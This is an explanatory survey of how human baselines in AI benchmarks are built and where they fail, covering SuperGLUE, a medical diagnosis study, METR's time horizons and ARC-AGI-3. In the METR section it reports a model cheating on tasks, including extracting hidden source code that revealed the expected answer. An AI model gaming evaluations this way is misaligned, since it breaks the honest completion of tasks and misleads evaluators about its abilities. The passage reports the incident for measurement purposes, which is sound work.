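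Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out a method that needs no second look. They first calculate the highest accuracy that the labellers could have, from how often they agree. Two people who are both right must give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Suppose also that when one person is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Then the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

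average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

where the average includes each person paired with themselves, an agreement of 100%. Shared mistakes also count as agreement, so people who make the same errors get a limit well above their true accuracy.

The researchers next find a lower bound on the machine's accuracy. They combine the human labels, for instance by majority vote, and count how often the machine matches the combined label. This count credits the machine with mistakes it shares with the humans, but it also penalizes the machine when it is right and the combined label is wrong. If, among the items with a wrong combined label, the machine is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake, its true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of matches.

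Suppose three people label 10,000 photographs and each pair agrees on 81%. There are nine ordered pairs, three of them a person with themselves, so the average agreement is

(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) / 9 = 0.873

The square root is 0.935, so the average person is right at most 93.5% of the time. A machine that matches the majority vote on 96% of the photographs is right at least 96% of the time, which is at least 2.5 points better than the average person. After allowing for chance in the choice of photographs, Xu and colleagues' formula gives about 99% confidence that the machine is better. With the same percentages but only 1,000 photographs, the formula gives almost no confidence that it is.

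The method compares the machine with the average labeller, not with the group. If the three people in the example were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right on 97.2% of the photographs, so the machine's guaranteed 96% would not show that it beat the vote.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, for which a computer supplied the most common colour or shape, and both held. They then applied the method to language tasks, including one of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator was right at most 90.4% of the time, and the best program at least 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, the confidence that the program was better was over 99.9%. The best program also did better at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, but with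 only 1,821 items the confidence was 62%.

The assumption about the machine's errors is doubtful for ImageNet. On the 4,150 photographs with a wrong old label and a valid new one, EVA-02 gave a right answer by ReImageNet's labels about 1,400 times and repeated the wrong label at least 1,370 times. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of answers known to be right. For ImageNet, these would have to come from better evidence than another opinion on the photograph, such as the biologist's identification of the sidewinder.

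## How human baselines are made and where they fail, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who built language benchmarks had the same problem as those who compared machines with people on ImageNet. They published human scores, programs passed them within a year or two, and other researchers then looked more closely at how those human scores had been obtained.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, combines nine tests of English into a single score. In one test, a program has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Programs passed the human score by mid-2019. SuperGLUE, a harder successor from 2019, has ten tasks, secret test answers and a scoring server much like ImageNet's. Programs passed its human score in January 2021.

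*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reported that people ranked 23rd in the public rankings for GLUE, eighth for SuperGLUE and 30th for SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. On RACE, which takes its questions from English exams in Chinese schools, people ranked 21st, almost 20 points behind the best program. A gap that large could mean that the program was very good or that the human score was poor. People were still ahead on some other benchmarks at the time, including one that covered dozens of languages.

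On SuperGLUE, the best programs beat people on six of the ten tasks. Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because the conditions held people back and helped the programs.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. It concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how far people and models differ. It also provides a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. SuperGLUE's human scores show what can go wrong at each of these steps.

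### Whom to test, and how many

Deep Blue played the world chess champion, and IBM's Watson program played two star contestants from the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language researchers had no champion reader to compare their programs with. According to Declerck and colleagues, these researchers often estimated human performance loosely and treated the result as a fixed level that programs had to beat.

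SuperGLUE's human scores came from very different groups of people. Among its reading tasks, researchers used 2,257 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for ReCoRD and four native speakers for MultiRC. With only four people, we cannot tell how much another four would have differed. Hiring thousands avoids that problem, but it does not ensure that the workers are skilled or careful.

Who should be tested also depends on how the answer key was made. In the WiC task, people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The answer key is based on dictionaries, which often separate meanings that most readers would consider the same, so a lexicographer has an advantage. The annotators who set the human score of 80% were not lexicographers, and the researchers did not show them the dictionary's list of meanings. Their score is a fair estimate of how often ordinary readers agree with a dictionary,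 but it does not show how well people can do the task.

Many benchmark makers leave out basic facts about their annotators, such as how many there were and where they came from, so readers cannot tell which people a program has beaten.

### Training and pay

SuperGLUE collected its own human baselines for six of its ten tasks. Workers first practised on examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the real test. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but the score describes roughly the better half of those who tried, not the average person.

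The screening for another task, RTE, was weaker. Annotators judge whether one statement follows from another, so there are only two possible answers. RTE's human score came from a 2019 study of human performance on GLUE, which also includes the task. To qualify, annotators had to get at least 13 of 20 practice examples right (65%). Someone guessing at random would do that about 13% of the time, so a few guessers could have qualified. Combining five people's answers to each question would have limited their effect on the score.

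Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 an hour for the six tasks that SuperGLUE ran itself. The first version of SQuAD paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to finish five questions in two minutes, which is 24 seconds and six cents per question. At that rate, workers had little reason to reread a difficult paragraph.

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the programs' lead on ReCoRD. They raise the same possibility for MultiRC, where people made errors on 18.2% of simple right-or-wrong judgements and the rate of pay is unknown. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in difficulty as well as pay, so the scores don't show how much pay mattered. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to two randomly assigned groups of workers and paying only one group a bonus for right answers.

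### The same questions and instructions

On almost every SuperGLUE task, programs answered the full test set but people answered only part of it: 300 of the 1,400 questions in WiC, 500 of the 3,000 in RTE, and 100 in BoolQ, about 3% of that test. Declerck and colleagues call this the most glaring problem with the comparison. But the questions were picked at random, so the smaller sets should be no easier or harder on average. Their main effect is to make the human scores less precise, which matters a great deal when human and program scores are close.

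Differences in preparation are probably more serious. The leading programs had trained on large sets of examples with the official answers, whereas people typically saw some guidelines and 20 or 30 examples. A program can therefore learn how the test's makers tend to decide doubtful cases. Early in 2023, researchers tried ChatGPT on the same tasks without such training, and it scored 85.2% on RTE and 64.6% on WiC, compared with 93.6% and 80% for people. Familiarity with the tests may therefore explain some of the specialised programs' success, though ChatGPT may also have done worse for other reasons.

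Mistakes in the answer key can increase this advantage. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and be marked wrong, while a program may have learned to repeat such mistakes, as classifiers did with ImageNet's wrong labels.

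### Tools, time and equal constraints

The five trained people in the ImageNet comparison of 2020 could consult a 400-page guide and spend 40 minutes on one photograph. They would surely have made more mistakes at the pace SQuAD recommended, even with the same eyesight and knowledge.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence from performance, two terms he takes from linguistics. Competence is what a person or machine knows or can do, and performance is what it actually does under particular conditions. People who know a language well still stumble over words when they are tired, and their mistakes are poor evidence about their knowledge of grammar. Firestone argues that a difference in performance shows a difference in competence only if the human and the machine worked under comparable constraints.

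Researchers can make the constraints on people and machines comparable by limiting either one. The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, so an experimenter might blur the outer parts of the pictures given to a machine. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so people should have to choose from that list too, even if they would naturally use other words.

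Andrej Karpathy, the single annotator behind ImageNet's 5.1% human error rate, had to use the list of labels, but his conditions still differed from GoogLeNet's. In 18 of his 76 errors, he had not realised that the right label was an option. GoogLeNet could not make that mistake because it scored every label for every image. Those 18 errors count fully towards Karpathy's error rate, but they are almost no evidence of how well he could see.

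The obvious reply is that people deciding whether to use a machine need to know about performance. If a radiologist misses a tumour at the end of a long shift, it does not help the patient that the radiologist would have found it in the morning. It also does not matter to a hospital whether a program does better because its judgement is better or because it never gets tired.

The reply is right about such decisions, but a fair test then requires people to work as they would in the job, with their usual tools, colleagues and time. Answering a reading question in 24 seconds for six cents is not a job that anyone plans to hand over to a program, and a baseline made this way shows neither what people can do nor how they perform at work.

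### An average, a vote or the best person

After people take a test, researchers have to combine their answers into a single score. For WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, they averaged the scores of individual annotators. For most of the other tasks, they had several people answer each question and scored the majority's answer.

This choice can matter more than any difference between programs. Suppose five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right if at least three are, which has a probability of

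10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The same five people therefore score 80% as individuals and 94% as a group. Real people share some of their mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this. Still, the best program on WiC scored 77.7%, only 2.3 points below the individual average, and it would probably have been much further below the score from a group vote.

SuperGLUE's overall human score combines results from groups on some tasks with results from individuals on others, so it represents neither a typical person nor a consistent group.

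For the first version of SQuAD, researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and compared it with the other workers' answers. Workers had to highlight the shortest piece of text that answered the question. If one highlighted "1914" and the others "in 1914", an exact comparison would count the first as wrong, although everyone had understood the passage. Declerck and colleagues think that this method probably made people look worse than they were. The best program beat people by 8.3 points on this version and by 4.1 points on SQuAD2.0, where researchers used a majority vote and advised workers to spend a minute on each question. SQuAD2.0 also has different questions, so the vote and the extra time may not explain the smaller lead.

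The highest score in a group is partly luck, as it was for the best of the five people tested on ImageNet. Testers can avoid this by giving the top scorer a second set of questions and reporting only the new score.

### How much chance there was in SuperGLUE's scores

The human scores have wide margins of error because they are based on few questions, even without counting differences between annotators. The table shows the five tasks scored by the percentage of correct answers. For the two perfect scores, the lower limit of the interval is the true accuracy that would produce 100 correct answers in a row 2.5% of the time.

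| Task | Questions people answered | Human score | 95% interval | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 | 89.0% | 82.9% to 95.1% | 92.4% |
| RTE: does one statement follow from another? | 500 | 93.6% | 91.5% to 95.7% | 96.0% |
| WiC: does a word keep its meaning? | 300 | 80.0% | 75.5% to 84.5% | 77.7% |
| COPA: which cause or effect is more plausible? | 100 | 100% | 96.4% to 100% | 99.4% |
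| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 100 | 100% | 96.4% to 100% | 98.6% |

On four of the five tasks, the best program's score falls inside the human interval, so the program's lead on BoolQ and people's leads on WiC, COPA and WSC could be due to chance. On RTE, the best program was 2.4 points ahead of people, slightly more than chance would easily explain, but the other four leading programs scored between 92.6% and 94.1%, about the same as people.

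### What a report should say about its baseline

Readers can judge these choices only if the makers of a baseline describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge, lists what AI companies should publish. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It raises the concern that companies cite test results as evidence about whether a model is dangerous, but often leave out basic details of the method. Some companies, for example, have reported that a model scored above the human average without saying how expert the humans were.

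A company that follows the standard has to describe the people it tested and how it recruited them, report their scores, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how it got them to do their best. The differences between the tests matter because companies sometimes alter a test. For its model o3, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into open questions to make it harder and more realistic. People taking the multiple-choice version could pick the answer from a list or guess, so their score would be too high to compare with a model's score on the open questions.

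If a company has no human baseline, for instance because each attempt would take an expert several days, the standard requires it to explain why a baseline was not appropriate or feasible and to offer another point of comparison. For model scores, companies must also report a measure of uncertainty and the number of times they ran the test. If publishing a detail could help someone misuse the model, the company can instead show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

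The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could meet it by honestly describing a baseline from one tired annotator. But disclosure lets other people find such a weakness, as it did with Microsoft's ImageNet claim of 2015.

### MAI-DxO and the physicians

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. Microsoft AI announced the work in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described an earlier version of the study in detail, including the method and the physicians.

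The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The physician or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers the questions and supplies the test results. If the file does not mention a test, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

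MAI-DxO runs on an ordinary language model, which plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes.

The table shows the results of both studies. The 2026 figures are from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

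| Study | Cases | Could physicians use reference materials? | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Journal cases (304 for MAI-DxO, the latest 56 of them for physicians) | No | 19.9% | 85.5% |
| 2026 | 304 journal cases | Yes | 36.1% | 83.2% |
| 2026 | 325 emergency cases | Yes | 46.8% | 80.3% |

The physicians in the 2025 study were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. They were far better qualified for their task than most of SuperGLUE's annotators. But generalists do not normally solve such cases alone, and a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the physicians in the 2026 study were again general practitioners and internists working individually, and the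 study did not test specialists or medical teams.

The physicians of 2025 also had to work without search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues banned these because the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves, which in Firestone's terms is competence. Doctors at work can look things up, so the 19.9% was a poor measure of their performance in practice.

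Physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials, and their accuracy was 16 points higher than in the earlier version of the same comparison. Their score nearly doubled, while MAI-DxO's barely changed. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the number of cases, so the materials may not explain the whole increase.

The researchers set no time limit in 2025 but asked each physician to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, which seems short for some of the hardest diagnoses in medicine. They also ordered fewer tests than some of the programs. Their tests and visits would have cost an average of $2,963 per case, compared with $7,184 for the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5%. But the difference in spending does not explain the result, because another version of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time at a cost of about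 $2,400 per case.

Unlike most of SuperGLUE's human scores, the physicians' 19.9% is an average of individual results. The best physician was right 41% of the time. If all 21 had a true accuracy of 20% and saw 36 cases each, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%. The best physician was therefore probably better than average, but by less than the 21-point gap in scores. MAI-DxO scored 85.5% by running several panels on each case and having another panel choose among their answers. Comparing it with individual physicians resembles comparing six networks with Karpathy on ImageNet. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a hospital team.

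Like SuperGLUE, the 2025 study tested humans on fewer items than programs, giving the physicians only the 56 most recent cases and the programs all 304. This made the physicians look slightly better by comparison, because the programs tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the language models finished training, so the models could not have memorised the answers to those. The later study used newer models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so ruling out memorisation there would require newer cases.

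A program that marks diagnoses might favour the wording of another program, and the marking program used in 2025 ran on the same language model as MAI-DxO, o3. To check its marking, physicians marked 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 made by people. They disagreed with the program on five of the 112, and thought it too strict in four of those. Biased marking therefore cannot account for a gap of more than 60 points.

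The gaps in the 2026 study, 47 points on the journal cases and 33.5 on the emergency cases, are also too large to be due to chance. A gap of about 7 points would be enough to rule out luck in the choice of cases, even if we count each case only once regardless of how many physicians attempted it.

The figures are therefore strong evidence that MAI-DxO diagnosed these simulated cases better than individual generalists with reference materials. Most of this advantage comes from the language model rather than the panel of doctors it plays. UA.News reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt was right on 78.9% of the journal cases. The panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case, but it made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases.

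The evidence is much weaker for ordinary medical practice. Every patient in the journal cases has something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease in a healthy person. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, a system that finds eight of them but also suspects the disease in 5% of the others would raise about 50 false alarms. The emergency cases are more typical, but the hospital went on to admit all of those patients, so neither set includes people with a headache who could safely go home.

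A text conversation also hides much of what a doctor would notice in person, such as how a patient walks or breathes. This makes the conditions more equal, since MAI-DxO cannot see the patient either, but it makes the physicians' scores less useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the system. A hospital would also want to know how well physicians do with the system's help, which testing the two separately does not measure. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients who agree will use MAI-DxO alongside their standard treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the decisions of doctors who have met the patients.

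## People as a unit of measurement, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft's study used the physicians' score as a level for MAI-DxO to beat. Once a program has beaten such a level by a wide margin, later programs can only beat it again. Since 2025, several research groups have instead used human performance as a unit for measuring how much a machine can do. The unit may be the time a skilled person needs for a task, the number of moves a person makes in a game, or the improvement people achieved on a research problem. Similarly, Go players have long expressed the gap between two players in handicap stones.

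### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known unit is human working time. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses it to report a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method because individual benchmarks saturated too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and those of 2025.

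The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed people on most of them. Picking the shell script from a list of four files takes 3 seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. An ordinary average would give 75 minutes, because the slow attempt would count for more.

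Each model then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a curve, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any β, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

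Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks. Then (t/h)^β must be 0.25 for the shorter tasks and 4 for the longer ones. Both this value and the task length increase 16-fold, so β must be 1. Since 15/h = 0.25, h is 60 minutes. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, although none of its tasks took an hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In METR's data, too, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

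The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent and the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating. But Elo ratings come from the results of games, while METR sets a task's difficulty by how long people took, even if the task is much easier or harder for models than others of the same length.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a one-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every one-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third,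 never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

GPT-2's 50% horizon was 2 seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon more than triples each year.

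In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That would mean the horizon had been doubling in less than four months, on average, since o3. But the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the doubling time since o3 was about seven months, the same as the old trend. METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks in January, although it found that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

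The interval was so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the long tasks. Suppose a test's longest tasks take eight hours, there are ten of them, and β is 1. A model that completes seven has a horizon of about 19 hours, compared with 32 hours for eight and 72 hours for nine. A single faulty task could therefore double the result. Choices in the analysis also matter more for models that complete most of the long tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

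In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a further problem, cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model with its usual setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depends mostly on how one counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
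|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The usual rule is the most defensible of the three, because a model that copies the answer has not done the task. But it may underestimate the model, which might have completed some of those tasks without cheating if it had to.

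### Whose hours

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times, so METR advises readers to think of its tasks as work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

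Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much such problems matter. An error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so 12 hours could become 5 hours or 28. METR also ignores the people who failed. A task that half the people who tried it could not finish is probably harder than the successful times suggest, and taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

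The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as the ideal reference person, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would be the same. Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against the horizon of any one model than against the trend. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

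Human time would be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI even if it were measured perfectly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving at a steady rate.

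### The price of timing long tasks

METR could narrow its intervals by adding longer tasks, but people would have to do those tasks first. Two human baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the baselines in the original study.

The real total would be higher, because METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, excluding the very short tasks. At that rate, two successful baselines per task would require about 6,200 hours if failures take as long as successes. That is about $940,000 at $150 an hour, and finding and supervising the people could bring the total to more than $1 million. A stronger model might make the new tasks obsolete before the work was finished.

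Researchers sometimes estimate how long a task takes people instead of timing them. Kwa and colleagues did this for 21 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post, notes that estimates are more common for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the latest models.

Contests can supply human times more cheaply. At a hacking competition in March 2025, 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes how the organisers of the competition's AI track used such results to calculate a time horizon for hacking, with the top 1% of human teams as the reference. If they had used slower teams, every challenge would have counted as longer, and the same AI would have had a longer horizon. However, few contests last 32 hours, and contest problems are as tidy as METR's.

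### Clean tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. They involve no colleagues or rivals, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few of them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

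OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's agents performed on its own research work. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

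If we fit METR's curve to these figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. Both are far below the 11 hours METR estimated for a model released in June, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, as fast as anything in METR's original trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. All four results are rough because they lie below or near the bottom of the range that OpenAI reported.

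Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap at 80% success is growing. The data support him on what AI can do now. Whether they support him on the speed of progress depends on whether one needs a model that succeeds half the time or one that is usually right.

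Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR changed its tasks in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks require human judges again, which brings back the difficulty ImageNet had with its answer key.

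### ARC-AGI-3 and the number of moves

Human time also fails as a measure when people and machines find different things hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a common currency for very different tasks, but points out that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

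ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 environments, each a small game without instructions. The player has to discover by experimenting what the controls do and what the goal is. People with no prior knowledge solved every environment, but the games were almost impossible for models.

The foundation counts actions instead of hours. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each environment for the first time, and the second-best of them becomes the reference. On each level,

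score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require a deeper understanding of the game.

The second-best of ten players is, on average, better than about 80% of first-time players. Leaving out the top player makes the reference depend less on one lucky game. Squaring the ratio penalises models that try everything until something works, but it makes scores hard to interpret. For example, a model that takes 1.4 times as many actions as the person scores only about 50%.

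At launch the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The foundation planned to stop a model after five times as many tries as the person needed. Under that limit a model would score at least 4% on any level it completed, so an average below 1% means the models failed to complete most levels.

They did not stay there long. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores from the next few months, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September's. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%.

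| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

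For comparisons with people, the adapted setup seems closer to equal conditions, because people also remember the reasons for their last move. It also contains no hints about the games, unlike the custom-built software with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The standard setup is fairer for ranking models from different companies, since every model gets the same treatment.

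On the adapted setup, the score has almost stopped being useful for measuring the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer actions than people, and includes ARC Prize's caution that saturating the benchmark does not prove a machine has general intelligence. A model that needs half as many actions as the reference player would score 400% without the cap, but officially it scores 100%, the same as a model that only matches the player.

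### A share of what people discovered

A human invention could also serve as the unit. Testers would choose a recent method of training AI systems that people had invented and the models had not seen, then ask each model to come up with one as good. A model's score would be the share of the human method's gain that it achieves:

share = (model's result − old result) / (human result − old result)

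Suppose the old method scores 60 on a test and the human invention scores 80. A model whose method scores 63 has achieved 15% of the 20-point gain, and one whose method scores 60.4 has achieved 2%.

The Atari scale works in the same way, but its human baseline was weak. A successful invention would be an unusually strong baseline, because testers would choose it only after it had worked. Many other researchers were presumably looking for improvements at the same time and found smaller ones or none. A score of 15% therefore wouldn't mean that a model was 15% as good as a typical researcher, who might also score far below 100%. The test would also use only one invention, and a different one might give quite different scores.

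METR has tried to include the cost of failed ideas, for both people and AI, by comparing them in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent get the same improvement for their money. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates, it put the human cost of each 1% speedup at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

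### Where each unit stops working

Using working time to measure difficulty assumes that harder tasks take skilled people longer and that some of them can finish. The measurement therefore becomes expensive when a task takes 32 hours, and it is impossible for problems no person has solved, such as a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades before a model proved it.

Counting actions avoids the expense, because ten newcomers can play a short game in an afternoon, but it assumes that only actions matter and ignores how much computing a model uses to think. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in computing, which has no effect on its score. The foundation could remove the cap and keep ranking models that beat the reference player, but every game has a minimum number of actions needed to discover the rules and win, and scores would bunch together again near that number.

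Measuring a model by its share of a human gain sets no upper limit, since a model could find a better method than people did and score 150%. But the measure only works with discoveries that the models have not read about, and these do not stay secret. Once a model has read about the human method, its result no longer measures invention, so testers would need a new discovery for each generation of models.

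People's growing use of AI could change all three units. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on its eight-hour research tasks, which probably helped them finish faster. If a person with AI help finishes an eight-hour task in four hours, the task counts as half as long, and the same model gets a shorter horizon. METR could ban such help, but its task times would then reflect a way of working that fewer and fewer programmers use.

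## Tests that continue past human performance, 2022 to 2026

Counting working hours or game moves only works for tasks that people can also do. Ordinary benchmarks have a different limit, which is saturation.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues gave each of their 60 language-model benchmarks a saturation index. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

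R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

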